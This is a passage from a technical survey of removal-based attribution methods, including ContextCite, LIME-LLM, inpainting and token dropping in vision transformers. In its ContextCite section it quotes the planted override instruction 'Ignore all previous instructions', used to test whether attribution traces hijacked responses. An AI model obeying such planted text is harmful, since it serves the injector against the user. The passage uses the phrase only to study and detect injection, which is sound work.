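This view is easy to apply to language models because they accept any string of text. But removing words from a prompt may turn it into a different request, just as removing "not" from "The film was not bad" reverses the sentence's meaning.

Deletion works better on documents that accompany a question. An assistant that searches the web could easily have missed a page, so the same question without that page's text is a realistic input. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses deletion to find which sentences led a model to its answer.

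1. The model answers a question from the full documents, and the program stores the answer.
2. The program deletes a random selection of sentences, each with a probability of one half.
3. It computes how probable the stored answer is, given the question and the remaining sentences. The model doesn't write a new answer.
4. After repeating this, it fits a linear model that predicts $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is that probability, from the sentences present. The fit favours solutions in which most weights are zero. The weights are the scores.

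This method is close to LIME, with sentences as features. In one example, 32 rounds of deletion were enough for 98 sentences, while deleting each sentence separately would take 98 rounds. Unlike occlusion, random deletion works when two sentences state the same fact, because it removes both in a quarter of the rounds, so both get credit.

The scores show what caused an answer, which may differ from what supports it. If a model misreads a sentence and gets a date wrong, nothing in the documents supports the date, but deletion can still point to the misread sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this tracing with planted instructions such as "Ignore all previous instructions", which can hijack a model's response. ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. This is good evidence because the researchers knew what had caused the response. They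 also report that ContextCite's scores predict the effects of further deletions well on three datasets, but this shows only that the scores are accurate about deletion. They mention that a placeholder could replace a deleted sentence, and treat this as a design choice.

Deletion has to be repeated for each new answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that uses deletions on training examples to learn which of the model's attention weights predict the effects of deletion. It then uses those weights alone to score how much each part of the text influenced a new answer. AT2 performs about as well as repeated deletion with far less computation, and it also works on the intermediate reasoning that some models write before answering. Because its scores are still meant to predict the effects of deletion, any problems with deleting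 text also apply to AT2.

### Words that tip a distribution

ContextCite keeps the answer fixed, but people sometimes want to know why a prompt tends to produce a certain kind of answer, such as a toxic or politically slanted one. Responses vary from run to run, so comparing one response before a change to the prompt with one after it is weak evidence of the change's effect.

In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) sample many outputs, have a separate classifier judge each one, and combine the judgements into a score. An explanation is a set of words whose removal moves the score past a chosen threshold, when removing only some of them would not. The program tries single words first, then combinations. When GPT-2 received "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times, the average sentiment of its stories was negative.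 Without "horrible", the average was positive, though some stories were still bleak.

That illustration deletes the word, but the main experiments replace it with underscores. Goethals and her co-authors point out that underscores give the model a sign that something is hidden, while deletion doesn't. They don't measure how much this difference matters. They also tried the models' own mask tokens and report results comparable to those with underscores.

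Their results suggest that the difference could be large. In one experiment, two small open models continued news headlines, and a classifier judged whether each continuation leaned right. For "Tesla to lay off more than 10% of workforce, report says", one model's output leaned right in eight runs out of ten. With "to" masked, it leaned right in none. If the true rate were still as high as 60%, a count of zero would occur about once in 10,000 tries, so masking probably had a real effect. But "to" has no political content, and a headline with a blank in it may prompt a different kind of text, so the effect may come more from the blank than from the loss of the word. Other explanations could be noise, since the published lists include words whose masking lowered the count only to five out of ten. A prompt with a true rate of 60% gives five or fewer in 37% of such samples.

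Taken together, the explanations contain some information. The researchers collected the 20 words that appeared in them most often relative to their frequency, and selected 100 new headlines rich in those words. The continuations leaned right 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. Replacing the words with synonyms lowered the figure to 31.4%, but the researchers did not compare this with replacing other words. A similar experiment on the sentiment of stories included such a comparison. Rephrasing the sentences named in the explanations lowered the negative sentiment score from 0.39 to 0.28, while rephrasing random sentences lowered it to 0.31, so most of the drop did not depend on which sentences were rephrased.

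### Comparing whole sets of answers

A classifier detects only the property it was built for. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, look for any change in the meaning of the answers. They replace one token at a time with tokens that have similar embeddings, sample several answers to each version of the prompt, and turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Then they compare the two sets of answers by their energy distance:

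$$E = 2\,\overline{d(y, y')} - \overline{d(y, y)} - \overline{d(y', y')}.$$

The first term is twice the average distance between an answer to the original prompt and an answer to the altered one. The other terms subtract the average distance among the answers to each prompt. If answers to the same prompt lie 0.2 apart on average, and answers to different prompts also lie 0.2 apart, the result is zero and the swap made no difference. If answers to different prompts instead lie 0.6 apart, the result is 0.8. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce such a value. The method needs no access to the model's internals, and it can reveal that legal advice depends on a client's name.

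Here the reference for each word is a near-synonym or a related word, so the method measures sensitivity to wording rather than the effect of removing the word. An essential word can therefore get a low score. Swapping "horrible" for "terrible" would probably change the dog stories little, so "horrible" would score low, even though leaving it out makes them more cheerful. Some replacements are also closer to the original word than others, a limitation the paper acknowledges, so a high score may mean only that a word had no close substitute.

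Rauba and colleagues compared word rankings across seven models and found little agreement. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had a rank correlation of 0.14, and the highest correlation between any two models was 0.44. They conclude that the models are sensitive to different things. Noise or unsuitable neighbours could also produce low agreement, and it is hard to tell these causes apart without known correct answers.

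### Reporting the reference

The main drawback of the first view is that every score is relative to a reference. Its supporters reply that the question itself requires one. Janzing and colleagues say that asking how far an input is responsible for an output makes sense only once we specify what the input should be instead. An applicant who asks "Why was I refused?" has some successful applicant in mind, and a good explanation should identify which one. On this view, researchers should report the reference with the scores, as they report the control group in a medical trial.

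The reply is convincing when people have a real alternative in mind, such as another applicant or an answer without a certain document. Sundararajan and Najmi admit that choosing a reference and interpreting the result takes effort, and that sometimes no choice is compelling. This is often true of photographs, because people rarely want to know why a picture shows a dog rather than a black rectangle. A bank could also disclose its reference and still choose one that hides the effect of age, although scores against several references would make that harder. And if the altered input is unlike anything in the training data, naming the reference doesn't make the model's response more typical.

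## Second view: fill the gap with plausible content

On the second view, removing a feature means treating it as unknown. A doctor who lacks a patient's blood-sugar reading considers what readings a patient of this age with these symptoms might have, and gives the most weight to the likely ones. Similarly, the explainer fills the gap several times with content that could plausibly have been there, runs the model on each version and averages the outputs.

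### Averaging over the possibilities

In conditional replacement, the missing values come from what is likely given the features that remain. With $x_S$ again for the features that stay and $\bar S$ for the removed ones,

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\, X_{\bar S}) \,\big|\, X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

The condition after the bar restricts the average to examples that match the input on the remaining features. Independent replacement has no such condition, so it also pairs those features with values that never occur with them.

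Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a photograph shows a wolf from two features, the background and the ears. For snowy photographs, it returns 0.9 if the ears are pointed and 0.3 if they are floppy. Half of all the animals in the data have pointed ears, but in snow 90% do. For a snowy photograph with pointed ears, removing the ears gives

$$\text{conditional: } 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.84,$$

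$$\text{independent: } 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.60.$$

If the classifier is right about complete photographs, 84% of the snowy ones show wolves. Someone who could see only the snow should therefore put the probability of a wolf at 0.84, not 0.60.

Covert and colleagues make this argument in general form. A classifier's output estimates the probability of a class given all the features, so its output for a partial input should estimate the probability given the features that remain. The laws of probability relate these two quantities, and they prove that, for a given model and data distribution, only conditional replacement respects this relation. Other methods respect it only under assumptions that are usually false. Filling with black pixels would be right if missing pixels were always black, and independent replacement would be right if the features were independent of one another.

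The proof matters only to someone who wants $v(S)$ to be a probability of this kind. Janzing and his co-authors want to know what happens when somebody sets the model's inputs, and the laws of probability don't require the answer to match that probability. Covert and colleagues concede this, and recommend conditional replacement for learning about the world from a model or for finding hidden influences such as a sensitive attribute. They say other methods may be preferable for studying how the model calculates, since conditional replacement can credit features that the model never uses.

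In the wolf example, removing the ears lowers the output by 0.30 with independent replacement but by only 0.06 with conditional replacement. Most of the likely fillings are pointed ears again, and these change nothing. If the filling matches the original with probability $q$, and $\bar f$ is the average output over all other fillings, the effect of removal is

$$f(x) - \bigl[q f(x) + (1-q)\bar f\,\bigr] = (1-q)\bigl[f(x) - \bar f\,\bigr].$$

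In this example, the effect is (1 − 0.9)(0.9 − 0.3) = 0.06. If the rest of the input determines the feature completely, as "nor" did for "neither", $q$ is 1 and the effect is zero, which supporters of this view can accept.

Conditional replacement makes removing one feature at a time a poor choice. When Covert and colleagues closely approximated it for a network that reads handwritten digits, removing single features had a negligible impact and produced noisy maps. Shapley values worked better, presumably because they also measure what a feature adds when most others are missing. For a handwritten 4, the Shapley map highlighted the empty space at the top that distinguishes it from a 9. Filling with zeros would have given that space no credit, because its pixels are already black.

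### From Gaussian patches to generated backgrounds

For photographs, nobody can collect all the pictures that share a given set of pixels, so every method has to approximate the formula. For their version of Prediction Difference Analysis, in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) assumed that a pixel depends mostly on its immediate neighbours, and in the same way everywhere in an image.

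1. It selects a patch of 10 by 10 pixels and the square of 14 by 14 pixels around it.
2. It draws new content for the patch from a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, given the surrounding ring of pixels.
3. It runs the classifier on ten such versions and averages the probabilities.
4. It compares the average with the original probability, then moves the patch and repeats. A pixel's score is the average over all the patches that contained it.

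The comparison uses the base-2 logarithm of the odds, $p/(1-p)$. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the odds fall from 4 to 1, and the patch scores $\log_2 4 - \log_2 1 = 2$. Explaining one photograph took 20 to 70 minutes, depending on the network.

Zintgraf and her co-authors point out that a pixel now scores high only if it is relevant to the class and hard to predict from its neighbours. They compared this method with independent replacement, which took patches from the same place in other photographs, and found that the conditional maps concentrated more on the object. In a picture of a saxophone, independent replacement gave high scores to pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours, and the researchers consider those scores too high. Someone who holds the first view could reply that the network may well use those pixels.

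A Gaussian distribution can't reproduce feathers or grass, so the altered images still look unusual. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, illustrate the problem with a photograph that a network labelled "ptarmigan" with a probability of 0.44. Replacing part of the bird with Gaussian content lowered the probability to 0.19, and replacing part of the background lowered it to 0.16, so the background seemed slightly more important than the bird. Yi and colleagues then trained a neural network on the classifier's training images to draw 8-by-8-pixel patches that fit their surroundings. With these patches, changing the background made little difference, and the map highlighted the bird.

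Other researchers used inpainters, generative models that fill in missing parts of photographs. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) introduced FIDO, which combines an inpainter with a learned mask rather than a patch that slides across the image. FIDO searches for a small set of pixels that preserves the classification when the inpainter fills in everything else. In a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, the set included the net around the fish, which suggests that the classifier used the net as context.

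Yi and colleagues object that this inpainter always returns the same filling for the same gap, so one filling is used in place of an average over all the plausible ones. If half of the plausible fillings led to an output of 0.9 and half to 0.1, the correct value would be 0.5, but a single filling would give either 0.9 or 0.1. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, found that the inpainter also does poorly when only the important pixels are kept. Those pixels often show the animal, so the inpainter has to generate the whole background from it, which it was not trained to do. When they tried this on 50 photographs of birds, the inpainter put feathers and beaks into the scenery.

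They therefore removed the object instead and let the inpainter extend the background. They built the inpainter into Zeiler and Fergus's sliding patch, LIME, and a variant of Meaningful Perturbation, which looks for the smallest region whose blurring destroys the classification. To see how much each filling removes, they cut the birds out of 1,000 photographs and ran a classifier on the results.

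| Filling in place of the bird | Photographs still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| none (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| blur | 26.4% |
| grey | 13.3% |
| inpainting | 8.9% |
| random noise | 4.4% |

Noise removed even more information than inpainting, but left an obviously unnatural image. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right about 0.1% of the time, so the inpainted photographs still contained clues to the species, perhaps in the habitat.

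The larger benefit of inpainting was that the classifier no longer reacted to the mask. When LIME greyed out random superpixels, about 20% of the altered images received one of three labels, "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom), even though the originals came from many classes. With inpainting, the labels were spread almost evenly. In one photograph of a freight car, greying out background around the car lowered the probability of the right class from 0.832 to 0.003 even though the car was still in view, so such outputs can't sensibly explain the car's role in the prediction.

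The improvement in the finished maps was much smaller. Agarwal and Nguyen drew a box around the highest-scored area and checked whether it matched the object. LIME failed on 28.05% of the photographs when it used grey filling and on 26.55% when it used inpainting. A map also scores well on this test only if it outlines the object, so a correct map of a classifier that relies on snow would score badly.

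### Seals, boats and offices

Newer image generators produce fillings that people can hardly tell from photographs. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses one to examine a model that finds harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay. The model draws a box around each suspected seal and gives it a confidence score. The researchers counted boxes scoring at least 0.40 as detections, and 44 of the 76 test images contained at least one. A segmentation program traced the outline of each detected seal, and the generator, Stable Diffusion, then edited the image in three ways.

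| Edit | Edited images | No seal detected afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the seals with ice or water | 44 | 36 (81.8%) |
| Replace the seals with boats | 44 | 26 (59.1%) |
| Keep the seals and replace the background | 660 | 42 (6.4%) |

The researchers conclude that the detector relies on the shape of the seals rather than their surroundings, and the first and third rows together support this. However, seals on a beach disappeared from the output in 31.8% of cases, and the detector identified some clouds and studio objects as seals.

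The boat results are harder to interpret because Stable Diffusion painted a convincing boat in only 20 of the 44 images. The detector labelled half of those boats as seals. In the other 24 images, Stable Diffusion removed the seal but didn't replace it with a boat, so the 59.1% mostly reflects failed edits. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues suggest collecting more pictures of boats for training, which seems sensible whatever the exact percentage.

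Only the first edit comes close to conditional replacement. Ice is likely to appear in a gap between ice floes, while a seal in an office is deliberately implausible and tests the model much as independent replacement would. Even for the first edit, the researchers fixed the generator's random seed and used one filling per gap. They also report two edits that looked alike, but the model detected nothing in one and made a detection with a confidence of 0.45 in the other. Averaging over several fillings would show how common such differences are. The researchers also didn't repeat the removals with a flat patch, so the study doesn't measure what realistic filling adds.

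### When the inpainter paints the object back

Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) compare realistic filling with flat colours in *Inpainting Insights*. Their method, LILI, changes one step of LIME by using an inpainter called LaMa to fill the switched-off superpixels. They began with a photograph of a band-aid for which LIME failed to rank the band-aid first. Eight ways of choosing a flat colour also failed, but LILI succeeded.

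At first, the inpainter, LaMa, sometimes restored the feature it was supposed to remove. In one photograph, a mask over three rose hips left small traces of the fruit at its edges, and LaMa reconstructed the rose hips from them. Lindl and colleagues solved this by extending each mask a few pixels beyond the superpixel. This covered the traces, so LaMa continued the background instead.

By the definition of conditional replacement, though, LaMa's first fill was correct. Given the traces, rose hips were the most likely content, so $q$ was close to 1 and the score should have been close to zero. Widening the mask removes the traces too, which changes what the fill is conditioned on. It also removes some of the object's surroundings, and it wouldn't help if the fruit hung on a bush full of other rose hips, because the most likely fill would then be another rose hip. The researchers wanted a picture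 without the object, which conditional replacement doesn't guarantee.

One test of realism compared 10,000 photographs with 50,000 altered versions using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares a network's internal responses to two sets of images and is zero if the responses have the same mean and spread. LILI scored 6.7, and ordinary LIME, which filled each superpixel with its own mean colour, scored 30.5. LIME with the older inpainter that Agarwal and Nguyen used scored 56.5, so by this measure a flat colour was more realistic than the output of an early generative model. However, the distance doesn't show whether anything was removed, since an inpainter that painted every object back perfectly would score zero.

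For the quality of the maps they used 100 images and a measure called the saliency metric. It crops the image to the smallest rectangle that contains the highest-scored regions, enlarges the crop and runs the classifier on it. If $a$ is the crop's share of the image and $p$ the probability of the class, the metric is

$$\log\bigl(\max(a, 0.05)\bigr) - \log p,$$

so lower values mean that a small crop was enough for a confident prediction.

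| Method | Mask extended by | Mean saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | – | −1.625 |
| LILI | 0 pixels | −1.766 |
| LILI | 3 pixels | −1.816 |
| LILI | 8 pixels | −1.692 |

The best version of LILI beat LIME by 0.19, equivalent to getting the same probability from a crop about a sixth smaller. This gain is modest, and results varied widely across the 100 images. Extending the mask by 8 pixels gave a worse average than not extending it.

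LILI took about 12 seconds per explanation and LIME about 4. LILI's rankings also varied slightly more when the researchers repeated the random sampling. Agreement between runs was 0.852 for LILI and 0.889 for LIME, where 1 means identical rankings. Lindl and colleagues think this is because a superpixel no longer has a fixed replacement, since LaMa's fill depends on which other superpixels are missing. Agarwal and Nguyen had found inpainting more stable than grey, but they used different measures and 500 altered images per explanation, half of LIME's usual number.

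### Averaging over words

Text has an advantage here, because a language model can list the words that fit a gap and give each one a probability. Kim and colleagues, who gave the ptarmigan example, used this in a method they introduced called input marginalisation. It hides one token, takes the likely words from a language model, runs the classifier with each of them in the gap, and averages the outputs, weighted by the words' probabilities. They applied it to sentiment classifiers and to models that predict whether one sentence follows from another.

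For the two-word review "not bad", with invented numbers, the calculation might look like this.

| Word before "bad" | Probability of the word | Classifier's probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| not | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| very | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| so | 0.3 | 0.05 |

The average is 0.245, so "not" contributes 0.70 − 0.245 = 0.455, compared with 0.60 when the word was deleted in the earlier example. The contribution is lower partly because "not" itself fills the gap 30% of the time. All the sentences in the table are ordinary English, so the classifier is not reacting to a strange symbol.

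Listing the alternatives works for one gap, but with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, two gaps already have 900 million possible fillings, and LIME needs examples with many words missing at once. Two newer methods instead use a large language model, which can fill any number of gaps.

### LIME-LLM

LLiMe (Angiulli and colleagues, 2025) has a language model paraphrase the text and fits LIME's linear model to the paraphrases. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object that a free paraphrase changes vocabulary, syntax and tone together, so the linear model can't separate their effects. Their own method controls what changes. Rewriting a whole text is still useful for other questions, such as the effect of its tone.

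1. It chooses a mask, a list of which words stay and which are open. It opens words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, more often than others.
2. For each mask, a language model writes exactly one sentence. The words that stay must appear unchanged, and new text fills the open places.
3. Half of the sentences are neutral infills, for which the prompt asks the language model to preserve the classifier's original label. The other half are boundary infills, for which the prompt names a different label to aim for.
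4. The classifier scores all the sentences, 20 in total.
5. A weighted linear fit turns the outputs into a score for each original word. Sentences closer to the original in wording and meaning count for more.

Suppose a classifier labels "The plot was truly terrible" as negative. If "terrible" can be replaced, a neutral infill might be "The plot was truly dull" and a boundary infill "The plot was truly delightful". If "terrible" has to stay, making the sentence positive is much harder. Negative outputs therefore tend to occur when "terrible" is present, so the fit gives the word a high score.

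While developing the boundary infills, Mihaila and colleagues found a problem in text similar to the one with the rose hips. A language model asked to replace "terrible" tends to write something like "poor". The sentence reads well and fits its context, but the classifier's output hardly changes, so "terrible" looks unimportant. Their prompt for boundary infills therefore forbids synonyms of important words.

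This makes the scores more useful for finding the decisive words, but it abandons the principle behind conditional replacement. The infills no longer reflect what is likely given the remaining words, because the prompt specifies the label they should produce. In the example, the language model could also reach a positive label by changing "truly" to "hardly". The fit would then attribute to "truly" an effect that comes from "hardly". The classifier still produces every output, but its inputs depend on what the language model generates when asked for a positive review.

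Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on 50 film reviews from SST-2, 50 hateful or offensive posts from HateXplain and 50 ungrammatical sentences from CoLA. Human annotators had marked the words that justify each text's label. The measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a marked word gets a higher score than an unmarked one, so random scores would give 0.5.

| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
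|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM scores highest in every column, but 0.598 is not far above chance, and with only 50 texts the difference between 0.681 and 0.665 means little. The scores also vary with the language model that writes the infills. LLiMe scores below chance throughout, and on HateXplain it produced no valid explanation for 86% of the posts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

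LIME scored 0.255 on this task, which means that it usually ranked the marked words below the others. Mihaila and colleagues say that deleting words from ungrammatical sentences provides no signal, but a method with no signal should score about 0.5. Reversing LIME's ranking would give 0.745, better than any method in the table. The low score must have a systematic cause, perhaps that deleting more words from a faulty sentence makes it worse. The reported improvement of 135% over LIME is therefore a poor guide to how good the new method is.

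More importantly, the annotators marked the words that justify the label to a person, so agreement with them measures whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful. For the classifier that relied on "Posting" to recognise atheism, an explanation that named that word would have been faithful but scored badly. Mihaila and colleagues used only texts that their classifier labelled correctly, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because the atheism classifier was usually correct too. A language model that fills gaps according to human ideas of sentiment may also push the scores towards the words people would choose.

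### Resampling a model's own reasoning

A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, as many do, can fill the gap itself, without a second model. It samples each token from a probability distribution, so to find alternatives to a sentence, one can cut the text just before it and let the model continue again. The new sentences come from the same distribution that produced the original, so they aren't unfamiliar inputs. An image classifier can't do this because it doesn't generate images.

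*Thought Anchors* (2025) uses this method to find out which sentences matter most for the final answer. The researchers resample a sentence many times, let the model finish each version, and compare the resulting answers with those that follow the original sentence. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if both sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as the distributions become more different. For example, if 80 of 100 continuations reach the right answer after the original sentence, but only 50 of 100 do after the resampled ones, the original sentence has a clear influence. In two models, with 14 and 8 billion parameters, sentences used for planning or dealing with uncertainty had more influence than those used for calculating or recalling facts.

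Resampling a sentence can also bring back the same content. A model that would have written "Let me check this with a smaller case" may write "I'll try a simpler example first", or it may write something else and return to the idea three sentences later. The answers then stay the same even if the idea is essential. *Thought Branches* (2025) therefore resamples repeatedly and measures a sentence's resilience, meaning how persistently its content returns. This distinguishes sentences that have little effect from those that the model keeps replacing with equivalents, but it requires many more complete runs.

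Resampling a sentence also differs from filling a gap in a photograph, where the surrounding content stays in place. A language model continues only from the text before the gap, so everything after the sentence changes too. A plan's score therefore includes the effect of the calculations that follow from it, which may be one reason plans score higher than the calculations themselves.

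## Third view: make the model able to handle absence

Supporters of the first two views disagree about what to feed the model, but neither group changes the model itself. Supporters of the third view think the model should change. A hospital form can have a box for "not measured", and a model trained on such forms can learn what to predict when someone ticks it. Ordinary image and text classifiers have no equivalent, but designers can add one. They can train the model on inputs with parts blanked out, so that it learns to treat a blank as "unknown", or they can exclude the blanked parts from the computation. The prediction for a partial input would then be based on the remaining evidence rather than on the blanks themselves.

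Training a model on inputs with gaps could solve two of the problems that removal causes: the lack of a value for "unknown" and the unfamiliar inputs. It does not prevent leakage, since the model can still infer a removed "neither" from the "nor" that remains.

### Dropping patches from a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. The later layers update each token using information from the others, and this calculation also works with fewer than 196 tokens. Once the tokens include their positions, one can therefore delete those from an unwanted region and run the rest of the network on the remaining ones. A convolutional network does not allow this, because its filters need a number at every position.

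Jain and colleagues call this method dropping tokens. If the region doesn't follow the grid, they drop every patch that it touches, so slightly more than the region disappears. An alternative is to keep all the tokens and block attention to the removed ones. If $s_{ij}$ measures how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$, then $i$ gives $j$ the weight

$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,s_{ij}+A_j}}{\sum_k e^{\,s_{ik}+A_k}},$$

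where $A_j$ is 0 for a visible token and $-\infty$ for a removed one. Since $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, no token takes anything from a removed patch, and the remaining weights still add up to 1. *Cloak* (2026), which uses this technique to hide a robot's gripper from the model that controls the robot, describes it as equivalent to dropping the tokens at constant length. The block has to apply in every layer.

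### Crossword puzzles and mazes

Jain and colleagues compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. They removed patches from 10,000 ImageNet photographs by blacking them out for the ResNet and dropping their tokens for the transformer.

The researchers first looked at how the predictions were spread across classes. The photographs cover 1,000 classes about equally, so the predictions should too. With half of the patches missing at random, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", while the transformer's stayed nearly even. The ResNet also changed its label quickly when the researchers removed the least important patches first, so the loss of evidence can't be the main cause of the change.

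The new labels also differed in quality. The researchers measured how close in meaning each one was to the old label, using WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by how they are related. Once a quarter of the image was gone, the ResNet's new labels were largely unrelated to the picture. With parts of a flatworm missing, its label became "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on the parts. The transformer's label stayed "flatworm" in two cases and became "sea slug" in the third.

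For the ResNet, filling with the dataset's average colour or with random colours gave much the same results as black. Blur reduced the bias, but it removed less information, since the researchers could still roughly tell what was in a completely blurred photograph.

They then examined how this affects LIME. They explained each prediction eight times, using a different mask colour each time (red, green and blue were each either fully on or off), and compared the highest-scored patches for all 28 pairs of colours. They measured agreement by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on either. Two random lists of 20 out of 196 patches share about two, which gives a similarity of roughly 0.05. The ResNet's explanations for different colours agreed hardly more than random lists, so a user who switched from a black mask to a blue one would get an almost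 unrelated explanation of the same prediction. The transformer's explanations agreed perfectly because dropping tokens involves no colour, so their agreement is not evidence that they were correct.

A further experiment did test whether the explanations fit the model. The researchers removed the highest-scored patches and counted how often the prediction changed, using four explanations for each network:

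1. LIME's explanation of the network itself;
2. LIME's explanation of a network with the same design but different random starting weights;
3. LIME's explanation of the other kind of network;
4. a random ranking.

For the ResNet, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate. Black patches apparently did so much damage that their placement hardly mattered. For the transformer, its own explanation changed the predictions fastest and its twin's came second, while the ResNet's explanation and the random ranking had little effect. One would expect this order if LIME had found something specific to the model. But the test removes patches the same way the explanation does, so it can't show that this way of removing them is right.

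### Where the benefit comes from

The main comparison changes both the type of network and the method of removal, so Jain and colleagues also tested the transformer with blacked-out patches. Even then, the transformer was far less biased than the ResNet, and dropping the tokens instead reduced the bias further. Much of the gap therefore comes from the transformer's general tolerance of damaged images, and switching a transformer from blacked-out patches to dropped tokens should bring a smaller gain than the main comparison shows.

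They also retrained both networks on images with half of the patches removed. The ResNet became much more stable and its four explanations became distinguishable, but the transformer hardly changed. They concluded that transformers need no retraining if one drops tokens. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) still relies on this conclusion, adopting token dropping because it avoids missingness bias.

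In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) removed random patches in several ways and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved from those for the full image. Without retraining, most methods worked well while less than a quarter of the patches were missing, but beyond that the predictions drifted from the full-image ones, even with blocked attention. After fine-tuning on partial images, blocking attention and setting the missing patches to zero both worked much better, so the fine-tuning seems to have mattered more than the removal method.

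The two studies used different transformers and measures. Jain and colleagues mostly counted changes of label, but the label can stay the same while its probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55. This drift matters for attribution methods because they usually work with the probabilities, and LIME and Shapley methods routinely remove half of the features or more. Using a transformer also doesn't guarantee sensible answers on partial images, because pretraining makes a difference. In *Growing to See* (2026), one model kept about 75% of its normal accuracy with half the input masked, while another with a different pretraining method kept about 52%.

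### Layer masking for convolutional networks

Many classifiers in use are convolutional, and their owners may not want to replace them. Balasubramanian and Feizi developed layer masking, which makes such a network skip a region of the image without retraining. The method carries the mask through the network along with the image.

1. Before each layer, it wipes the masked region and fills a strip along the inside of its edge with averages of the nearest visible values.
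2. The layer's filters run as usual.
3. A position in the result counts as visible if at least one of the values that went into it was visible. The rest stays masked.
4. The next layer repeats the procedure with the new mask.
5. Near the end, where the network averages over the whole image, the method rescales the average to the visible part.

The strip is necessary because filters that straddle the edge need a value from inside the gap. If that value is zero, filters that detect edges respond strongly to the border of the mask. The solution, called neighbour padding, accounts for much of the gain. Averaged over several kinds of segment and orders of removal, accuracy was 0.440 with grey, 0.450 with layer masking using zeros, and 0.560 with the full method.

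The difference was largest for square patches, the shape that had produced the crossword puzzles. The second column of the table gives ResNet-50's accuracy averaged over the whole process of removing such patches at random. The third column gives its accuracy after the researchers ran LIME with each kind of mask and replaced the 20 highest-scored patches with grey. A lower figure in this column means LIME found patches that mattered more to the network's predictions.

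| Mask | Accuracy during random removal | Accuracy without LIME's top 20 patches |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.701 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.609 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.334 |

The final test used grey, which should have favoured the explanations made with grey, but layer masking still did clearly better. The network classified more than 70% of the photographs correctly when half of their patches were removed at random.

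Layer masking guarantees that the hidden pixels have no influence on the output, but it still fills in some of the gap they leave. A position counts as visible when any of its inputs was visible, so the masked region shrinks from layer to layer, and a small gap can close completely. The method fills the gap by continuing the surroundings, which is similar to extending the neighbouring pixels inwards but repeated at every layer. If the hidden patch is part of a blue sky, the gap ends up looking like more sky.

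A simpler remedy is to train with grey patches, as many standard recipes for image classifiers now do. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a ResNet-50 trained this way tolerated grey masks very well, but that it still used the outline of the mask for classes such as sunglasses. More of the same training won't easily fix this, because a sunglasses-shaped gap is good evidence of sunglasses.

### Training on texts with gaps

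For text, Hase and colleagues propose Counterfactual Training. The only change from ordinary training is that every batch contains each example twice, once complete and once with most of its tokens missing.

1. For each example, the procedure picks at random whether to keep 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens.
2. It chooses the tokens to keep at random and removes the others, with the same operation that the explanations will use later.
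3. The shortened copy keeps the label of the original.
4. The model trains on both versions.

The third step can give the same text contradictory labels. If "a great film" loses "great", the model is trained to label "a film" positive, while another review may train it to label "a film" negative. The model then does best by predicting the share of positive reviews among texts with these words left, which is a reasonable meaning for "unknown". Hase and colleagues remove tokens at random because choosing them with an explanation method could take thousands of model runs per training example.

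In the comparison of removal operations on ordinary models, zero embeddings had lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than mask tokens did. Counterfactual Training nearly eliminated such differences. The only clear one left was 2.23 points, between blocked attention and zero embeddings when 80% of the tokens were missing. The training also raised accuracy on shortened inputs by up to 22.9 points.

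The comparison also included a fifth operation, the second view's approach of averaging over words that a language model proposes for the gaps. It was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, but the test was uneven. For the other four operations, the researchers removed ten different random sets of tokens from each text and took the majority verdict. Averaging over words was so slow that they used only one set. A majority of ten verdicts is more accurate than a single verdict if the errors differ, so some of the gap is not evidence against plausible filler.

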